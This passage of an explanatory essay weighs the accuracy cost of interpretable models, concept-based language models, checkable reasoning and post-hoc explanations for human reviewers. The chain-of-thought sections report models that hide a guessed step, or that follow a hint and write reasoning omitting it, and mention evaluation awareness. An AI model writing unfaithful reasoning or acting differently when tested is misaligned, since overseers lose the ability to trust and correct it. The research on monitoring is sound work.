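An old tree algorithm such as CART may also be at fault. Rudin blames such algorithms for much of the apparent trade-off. Billa and colleagues compared one with a newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree. The newer algorithm produces smaller trees, which are easier to read, but it was not consistently more accurate. Changing the algorithm may help with a particular dataset, but an analyst may gain more by trying a different type of interpretable model. On Bell's student data, for example, logistic regression closed a gap that the decision tree had not.

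A comparison may also count a model as interpretable even if people can't understand its features. A five-question decision tree is of little use to a patient if one question is about "GTP", a liver enzyme. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by avoiding such features. They asked 54 people to rate how understandable the features were in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about who smokes. They then built decision trees and random forests using either the five most predictive features or the five most understandable of the ten most predictive.

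Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two groups it has to tell apart. The more understandable features lowered it by 1.5 points for the tree that predicted which customers would leave, and by 0.5 and 0.2 points for the two smoking models. The remaining model improved by 0.2 points. These small differences come from a single split of each dataset into training and test cases, so the exact figures could change with another split. Choosing from the top ten did not remove all the jargon, since the understandable set for smoking still included "LDL", a type of cholesterol.

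An average can hide a large loss on some datasets. If interpretable models lose nothing on 70% of datasets, as in the INSEAD study, and the average loss over all datasets is 2 points, then the loss on the other 30% averages nearly 7 points. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes a related argument that overall leaderboard scores are good for picking a safe default model but undervalue a model that does far better than the rest on a few datasets.

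Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define the trade-off between performance and explainability as a claim about some real-world tasks, not all of them. A small average accuracy gap between simple and complex models therefore can't refute it. The gap on a lender's own applicants is more useful to that lender than the average. Crook and colleagues also doubt that people can always turn the patterns a network finds into features for a simple model, though their main examples are images and language.

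Faulty datasets also distort comparisons. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51, rejecting the others for reasons that included duplication, poor quality and unsuitable size. Some datasets leak the answer, meaning they contain information that nobody would have when making the prediction. Bell's student data had this fault, because the counts of absences and failed classes included the year the models were supposed to predict. The researchers point out that the leak helped both kinds of model. It may also have narrowed the gap between them, since even a simple model can use a feature that almost reveals the answer.

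### Manhole fires in New York

All these comparisons treat the data as fixed, but an interpretable model can lead people to correct the data, as happened in Rudin's New York power grid project. Starting in 2007, the team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using old equipment records and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers.

Complex methods, including boosting and support vector machines, did no better than logistic regression, which had the advantage that the team could discuss it with the company's power engineers. An engineer who sees the factors and their weights can object that one of them makes no sense, which gives the team a reason to check where the numbers came from. The engineers' comments helped the team find faults in the data and define the problem better. Rudin concludes that interpretability made the predictions more accurate overall.

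A benchmark would have shown the models tied, without measuring this benefit. Rudin suggests that easier troubleshooting may also explain why Hoadley's scorecard beat the neural network at Fair Isaac.

The manhole case is a single project described by a leading advocate of interpretable models. No other team tried to clean the same data using a black-box model and post-hoc explanations. The people reading the model were also experts who worked with the team that could fix the data. Aisha, the refused mortgage applicant, lacks their training and their access to people who could correct errors in hers.

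### Do people understand interpretable models better?

Researchers call certain types of model "interpretable". Bell and colleagues tested whether these models are interpretable to the people who would use them. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in real estate for the housing task. Each participant saw one opaque model and one interpretable model.

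All participants received a description of the model and a ranking of its most important features. People who saw the decision tree also got a diagram of it, and those who saw the linear regression got its formula. The opaque model was a random forest, and only some of the people who saw it got a SHAP chart of each feature's contribution. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

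On average, people did no better at either task with the interpretable models, and rated these models as significantly more confusing. People predicted the random forest's output best. With the tree, many assumed that the question at the top, or one at the very bottom, was the most important, although the ranking they had been given showed otherwise. The formula seemed to make it harder to work out the result for a single case. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded people.

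Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their experiment only partly supports this, because participants never saw XGBoost, the most accurate model. On the student data, the random forest that participants saw was no more accurate than the linear regression.

The prediction task may also have favoured the black box. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a student with many absences without knowing how the model works. That understanding is useful, but it differs from being able to check a calculation. To contest her refusal, Aisha would need to notice that the model had used an out-of-date ratio, and Bell's tasks did not test that kind of ability. Some participants also misread the question about the most important feature and answered for the case in front of them instead of the whole model.

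Herm and colleagues got a different result when they asked medical students to rate each model's explainability from 1 to 7. For the heart data, 100 students gave the decision tree a median of 6, the random forest 5, the linear regression 4, the support vector machine 3.5 and the neural network 2. For the brain scans, where the inputs were pixels, another 101 students gave the tree and the forest a median of 4 each, and the network 2 again.

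Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from what people saw and what they had to do. Bell's participants always had at least a ranking of features, but Herm's students got no explanation with the neural network, so its low score is unsurprising. Herm's students also gave their opinion of a model without having to use it, and people can like a tree diagram and still misread it, as Bell's participants did. The forest scored high because the students were rating something much simpler than the model itself, since they did not see all of its 100 trees.

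In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added post-hoc explanations to the neural network for brain scans. An image highlighting the area behind the prediction raised the median rating from 2 to 6, as did a set of similar scans with their predictions. An image showing which areas the network generally relied on raised it only to 3. The 98 participants preferred explanations of the individual case. However, they rated how good an explanation seemed and could not check whether it matched what the network had computed.

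## How much capability is lost in language models that people can follow?

A person can redo a scorecard's sum by hand, but no scorecard comes close to a large network at continuing text. People who want to follow a language model therefore have to settle for a less complete check. Some developers build readable concepts into the network, so that a person can see which ones contributed to each word. Others train the model to write out reasoning that a reader can check. Both methods can reduce capability, meaning how well the model predicts text and answers test questions.

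### Building concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network whose values stand for ideas that people can name. Suppose a bank's network reads the letters that applicants send with their forms. An ordinary network would turn a letter into thousands of unlabelled numbers and then into a score. A network with a concept bottleneck would first estimate how likely the letter is to mention a steady job, a recent debt or a dispute with a lender. It would then calculate the score from those three estimates alone, using a weighted sum much like the scorecard's. Training penalises the network for wrong concepts as well as wrong scores, so someone first has to label past letters with the concepts they mention. The network can lose accuracy because nothing outside the list of concepts can affect the score.

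Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, applies a looser version of this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Most language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how it chooses a token:

1. A network of 32 layers reads the text and produces a list of 4,096 numbers for the blank.
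2. Two small networks estimate which concepts are present. One covers 33,732 named concepts, and the other covers 101,196 unnamed ones that the model worked out for itself during training.
3. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The model adds up the lists of at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, giving more weight to those that are more strongly present.
4. The model subtracts this total from the original list. It keeps what is left over, called the residual, and adds it back in.
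5. From the result, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely.

The last step is a weighted sum, so the score of any token is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. In an invented example, "shelf" scores 5.7 as the next word after "she put the book on the", with 2.0 coming from named concepts such as furniture and libraries, 3.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.7 from the residual.

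No library of concepts existed on this scale, so Guide Labs had software tag millions of documents, merge the tags into concepts and name them. To check whether people recognised the concepts, it showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators also rated how well different names fitted the words. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other annotators had written averaged 3.50. The software therefore seems to name concepts well when the words have something in common, but sometimes they don't.

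### What the concepts cost

Adding the residual back restores the original list of numbers exactly, so Steerling's bottleneck, unlike the bank's, loses no information. Training still pushes the model to rely on the concepts, partly by dropping the residual at random.

Guide Labs also tried a strict bottleneck, with no residual, on a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible of four endings for a passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing would score 25%, so the strict version lost almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. The company kept the residual for that reason.

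To measure how much capability the looser version loses, the paper compared models trained with and without the concept module, at sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. It tested both diffusion models and ordinary models, which write one token at a time. The comparison used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Based on the rates in the paper, ten times more computing reduces the loss of ordinary models by 12.9% without the module and 14.9% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11.5% without it and 15.3% with it.

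Guide Labs concludes that concepts impose a small, fixed offset on the rate of improvement, not a penalty that grows with scale. If concepts had slowed improvement, the gap would have widened as models got larger. The concept models improved faster, but this is probably misleading because the concept library is the same size in every model. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest concept models start with a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. The company also thinks the measured rate is too steep. The runs are decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow over the range they cover, but weaker evidence of its size in a model that people would use.

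The listed computing budgets also span only a factor of about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, although the paper describes the runs as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs did not train a version of it without concepts. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small runs.

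The company therefore compared Steerling-8B with other developers' open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing. The table gives percentage scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school maths (GSM8K), and the average of seven tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
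| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8%, about 6 points more than Steerling-8B. In relative terms, that gap is close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. But Steerling-8B trails the best of the six by almost 16 points, and it trails LLaDA, another diffusion model, by 10.

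We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap the concepts account for, because the models also differ in computing and data. Guide Labs also made mistakes in training that weakened its model. The training text contained little maths or code, which the company noticed only at the end of the main run. The training schedule also hid too many words at once, which lowered the model's knowledge score. A further round of training raised that score from about 30% to 46% and the maths score from 14% to 44%, but nobody knows how much higher they would have been without these mistakes.

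The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

In Steerling-8B before instruction tuning, named and unnamed concepts together supply on average 87.6% of the size of a token's score, and the residual supplies the rest. In the "shelf" example, concepts supply 5.0 out of 5.7, or 88%, and this share would be the same if named concepts supplied only 0.1 of the 5.0. Up to 128 of the 160 concepts behind a token have no name, so a high share doesn't mean that a person could put most of the score into words.

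A concept's name can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The figure for how much the concept contributed would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand why it contributed. Researchers call this concept leakage.

One way to check a concept is to amplify it in the model and see whether the model writes about it. Guide Labs did this with 72 concepts, and another language model graded the results from 0 to 2. After the further round of training, the text averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept clearly and 1.06 for quality, so the concepts influence what the model writes, but imperfectly. With an earlier version of the model, describing the concept in the prompt had produced better writing, graded 1.59 for quality, though the text expressed the concept less strongly.

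The concepts explain only the final step. The 32 layers that decide which concepts are present are as hard to follow as those of any other network, and Guide Labs doesn't claim otherwise. The company does provide an estimate of which words in the prompt mattered most, which helps partly. If such a model were used on Aisha's letter to the bank, she might learn that "recent debt" counted against her and which sentence triggered that concept. That would be more useful than the three words in her refusal notice, even though it wouldn't explain the layers in between.

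Nobody has tried this design at the scale of the leading models, so the loss of capability there has not been measured. The concept module would make up less than 1% of the parameters at that scale, which is a reason to expect a small loss. Guide Labs also stopped at instruction tuning and did not add the reinforcement learning that developers use to produce reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

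### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A model's written working could help people follow it without any change to the network's design. But a correct solution can still be hard to check. Prover-verifier training addresses this with a game between two models. A prover writes a solution, and a weaker verifier estimates the probability that its answer is right. The prover must sometimes be helpful and sometimes argue as persuasively as it can for a wrong answer. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution. Ideally, it learns to accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one, however plausible. The hope is that if a weaker model can check the solutions, people can too.

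In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues tested this loss on grade-school maths, a result Kim and Lee (2026) recount in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. A model trained only to get the right answer was correct 80% of the time, while one trained in a prover-verifier game was correct 60% of the time. Kirchner and colleagues called this 20-point drop in accuracy a legibility tax, where legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a model's written reasoning.

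Kim and Lee attribute the loss to training one model to be both correct and checkable, so they use separate models for the two goals. They first train a solver to get as many answers right as possible, then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. In its other role, the translator is given the correct answer and trained to argue convincingly for a wrong one, so that the verifier learns to detect misleading solutions. Kim and Lee prove that if the translator and verifier both play this game perfectly, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is never fooled.

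The tests used small models, with Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. On 1,024 maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time. After translation the figure was 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A model trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

The loss of capability almost disappeared in this experiment, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to check the translations. They observed only that the translations became shorter and better structured during training. They also concede that their ordinary model may have done badly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution, which would make the loss look larger than it is. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, so the translator often had to write up a wrong answer, and the reader then relies on the verifier to catch it.

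Translation preserves the solver's accuracy because it happens after the solver has finished, which makes it a kind of post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, whether or not it uses the solver's reasoning. In maths this hardly matters, because a valid proof shows that the answer is right no matter how the solver found it. A loan decision has no such proof, so a translator could write a coherent case for refusing Aisha that never mentions the paid-off car loan behind her low score.

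### Do stronger models write clearer reasoning?

Reasoning models already write out their working, often called a chain of thought, without special training to make it checkable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scored this text for legibility, from 0 to 4, and for coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

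A model can score high on legibility and low on coverage, or the reverse. Suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. If the model writes only that it must take the square root of 25, it scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it hasn't explained where the 25 came from. If it writes a complete derivation in German, it scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

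The researchers gave five models hard questions in maths, science and abstract puzzles. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the reasoning behind the correct answers. The table shows the averages as percentages of full marks.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
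| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are very high, and Emmons and colleagues regard most of the differences between models as negligible. But Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The choice of grader also affects the scores a little. Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading.

The scores are less reassuring for someone who wants to contest an answer. The researchers left out wrong answers because a model struggling with a hard question can produce confused reasoning, which they didn't want to mistake for a lack of transparency. But wrong answers are the ones people need to challenge. The researchers also graded the models' full internal reasoning, whereas the user of a commercial model may see only a summary.

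Five models from 2025 are too few to show whether clarity rises or falls with capability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for a trend by following two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To measure how informative the reasoning was, they added hints to the questions and had a separate model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the judging model's success rate when the hint mattered multiplied by its success rate when the hint didn't. Rates of 80% and 75%, for example, would give a score of 0.60.

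The models' reasoning became more informative early in training and then mostly levelled off, although the models usually kept getting better at their tasks. When they trained on maths problems, the informativeness score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. More capable versions of a model sometimes gave more informative reasoning and sometimes less, depending on the subject and the model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that informativeness and capability are separate qualities. The training data made more difference. Adding exercises in following precise instructions raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.63. The reasoning was consistently less informative on harder questions.

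Developers also have a reason to make reasoning less complete, because every token costs money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly and graded its reasoning on coverage and legibility combined, again out of 4. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's answer easier to predict. This restored 56% of the loss on the science questions and kept 80% of the saving in length, but it restored only 24% of the loss on competition maths. Accuracy held steady or improved on competition maths and one other test set, so the clearer reasoning there took more computing but did not measurably reduce accuracy.

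Together, these studies don't show legibility or coverage steadily rising or falling as models become more capable. How developers train a model seems to matter more. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the pattern could have changed.

### Why readable reasoning need not be faithful

Reasoning can be clear, complete and correct and still not be what produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues give an example in their grading instructions. A model correctly works out that a triangle's longest side is 5, then decides this is wrong, applies an imaginary "law of triangles" and gets 2.92. It still gives 5 as its final answer. The reasoning earns full marks for legibility and coverage because a reader can follow it and it contains a sound route to 5. But it ends at 2.92, so it can't be a full account of how the model arrived at its answer.

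This can happen because the written reasoning and the answer come from the same network, and nothing forces the network to base one on the other. Training usually rewards the answer, so, as Anwar and colleagues point out, the reasoning takes whatever form helps to produce a good answer, which may not be the form that best informs a reader. It can leave out something that influenced the answer, or justify a choice that the network had in effect already made. For instance, if a user hints that the answer is B, a model may choose B because of the hint and then write a plausible derivation that doesn't mention the hint.

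The network may not need the written steps to answer easy questions. Emmons and colleagues argue that it has to use the text as working memory on hard ones, which makes the text more likely to contain the reasoning that mattered, so they tested only hard questions. They don't claim to have measured faithfulness. That would require comparing the text with what the network computed, and nobody can yet read a network's computation as a line of reasoning.

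### Explaining whole networks

The remaining option is to leave the model as it is and work out afterwards what happens inside it. As with LIME, this doesn't reduce the model's capability. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal numbers into features, each ideally with a single meaning. Researchers have found features for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. But Guide Labs cites evidence that these tools find different features when they start from different random numbers, and that random versions do as well as trained ones on some tests. A feature may therefore have a convincing label even if the model doesn't use it.

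Progress towards a complete explanation has been slow. Anthropic publishes its research on this in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its team wrote that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally". Neel Nanda, who leads similar work at Google DeepMind, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had shifted its focus to safety problems in today's models on which it can test its methods. One case study that influenced him was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

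## Do explanations help a human reviewer catch a wrong recommendation?

Many organisations keep an accurate but opaque model, add a post-hoc explanation and have an employee sign off each decision. At Aisha's bank, the loan officer would see the estimate of 0.82 next to a short list of the factors behind it, and could reject the recommendation if the list looked wrong. In principle, the bank keeps the network's accuracy and has someone who can stop its mistakes. But this only works if the explanation matches what the model computed and the officer spots more wrong recommendations with it than without it.

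### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME fits a linear formula to the network's estimates for altered copies of Aisha's file, counting the copies most like the real file more heavily. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 5,000 randomly altered copies for each explanation. In Aisha's formula, the estimate might fall by 0.006 for each extra percentage point on the debt ratio. The formula describes how the network responds to small changes around Aisha's file, and it may be badly wrong for an applicant with very different finances.

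SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the difference between Aisha's estimate and the average estimate among the features. Suppose the network uses only two features, the debt ratio and the length of the applicant's credit history, and Aisha's history is short. To leave a feature out, SHAP replaces her value with other applicants' values and averages the results.

| Values taken from Aisha's file | Average estimate |
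|---|---|
| Neither | 0.92 |
| Debt ratio only | 0.86 |
| Credit history only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.82 |

If we add the ratio first, it lowers the estimate by 0.06, and the history then lowers it by another 0.04. In the other order, the history lowers it by 0.02 and the ratio by 0.08. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders, so the ratio gets −0.07 and the history −0.03. These add up to −0.10, the difference between 0.92 and 0.82.

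Twelve features give 4,096 combinations, so KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, evaluates only a random sample of them. LIME also makes its copies at random, so running either method twice on the same file can give different results. Patel measured this on a model that used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

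Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before giving it to the model. The predicted answer changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the bands, the Shapley value for age changed substantially while the answer stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so an officer who read only the top three would usually have missed the change in the Shapley value.

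According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), LIME's explanations are especially unstable for patients who have few similar cases in the data or who are close to the point where the model's answer would change. A reviewer's judgment is most likely to matter in borderline cases like these.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the way both methods work. Many of the altered copies describe people who could not exist, so the developer can build a model that is biased when it assesses real people but not when it assesses these copies. Patel cites research by Slack and co-authors showing that the explanations for such a model can look harmless.

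### Does a simple explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the black-box model it describes must differ from that model in some cases. If it matched in every case, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a loan officer can't tell which.

An explanation can predict a model's every output and still be wrong about how the model produced it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict arrests. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula that includes race could imitate the scores well even if COMPAS never used race. She prefers to call such formulas "summaries of predictions"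 rather than explanations.

Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, also don't show what the network did with those parts. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog has a heatmap supporting "Siberian husky" that looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

Her objection applies more to LIME than to Shapley values, which aren't meant to copy the model. The −0.07 and −0.03 in the example are exactly right but incomplete, because they don't show that the ratio counts for more when the applicant's history is short.

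Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reply that every technology can fail, and that an imperfect explanation can still help someone trained to know its limits. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor can compare these with other test results and judge whether the prediction is sensible. They accept that this is harder with images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They also argue that explanations help developers discard clinically implausible models before they reach patients.

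This reply sets a lower standard than Rudin's. The explanation needn't be complete, or even always correct, as long as it leads the reviewer to check the right thing. In Aisha's case, the words "debt-to-income ratio" would be enough if they prompted the officer to check her list of debts.

### When explanations disagree

An officer who distrusts one explanation might ask for another, but the two may disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

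The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly reversed orders. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and still more on news articles, where every word is a feature. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between two other methods, which score individual pixels, was 0.001.

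Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

In some of these conflicts, both explanations are correct but measure different things. Suppose the bank's network treats all ratios above 45% alike. If LIME's copies of Aisha's file mostly stay above 45%, LIME will give the ratio almost no weight, because small changes to it make no difference. The ratio's Shapley value will still be large, because most applicants have lower ratios.

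An explanation also depends on the comparison group. If the bank compared Aisha only with applicants who also had a ratio of 50%, the ratio's Shapley value in the earlier example would fall from −0.07 to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same comparison group and have run for long enough before treating a difference between them as real. A data scientist can make these checks, but a loan officer with many files to review probably can't.

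An explanation also depends on which model a bank chose, so even a perfect explanation method could give different reasons for the same decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same person, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of cases, the two models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. An auditor could find sex among the top three features for one model but not for another that reached the same decision.

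### Clear models and missed mistakes

An interpretable model avoids all these difficulties because it shows the reviewer the real calculation, but the reviewer may still miss errors in it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

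In the first experiment, 1,250 people each saw one of four versions of the model or, for comparison, no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. For almost every apartment, all four versions predicted the same price, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people shown an eight-feature black box followed that model's advice. One apartment in the study had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when another 750 people did the task with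 prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from noticing the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights did no worse than the rest. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference among those who received it.

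The participants were laypeople working with one kind of model, and the findings about errors come from a few unusual apartments. Still, the findings make it doubtful that the bank could improve its officers' error detection simply by replacing the network with a scorecard. Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom case by reading the model's weights and seeing where it would fail. People processing one case after another don't use the weights this way, though someone with time to look for a model's weak points can.

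### More agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong

Studies before 2020 often reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

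Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants saw its recommendation and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

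On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the recommended answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a human expert had prepared them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

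More recent AI doesn't seem to have changed this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Each person saw 16 listings, chosen so that the advice was right for 75% of them. Some people saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, two separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the specifications), or all of these.

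| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Final accuracy, shown in the last column, was highest with the fullest display. But it is three quarters of the first percentage plus one quarter of the second, so it rises when people simply agree with the advice more often. If the advice had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain of 5.1 points between the first row and the last would have shrunk to 0.6. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra information did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong.

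The separate effect of written explanations was a little more favourable. They made people significantly more likely to follow right advice, and the drop in how often people rejected wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Separate verdicts made people significantly less likely to reject wrong advice. People took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although matching verdicts were no more likely to be right, and they ignored disagreement.

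### Automation bias among clinicians

These experiments used members of the public, but professionals are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the rates in a real clinic could differ.

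Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with a biased model's. About half also got explanations in the form of chest X-ray heatmaps.

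| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Heatmaps appear to have recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost to the biased model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heatmaps might help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up the full loss.

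The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Cinà and colleagues could answer, perhaps correctly, that heatmaps are the weakest kind of explanation and that clinicians would do better with features they can check, such as glucose levels. But the highlighted phrases in Bansal's study and the written reasons in Mishra's were also easy to understand, and they didn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice overall.

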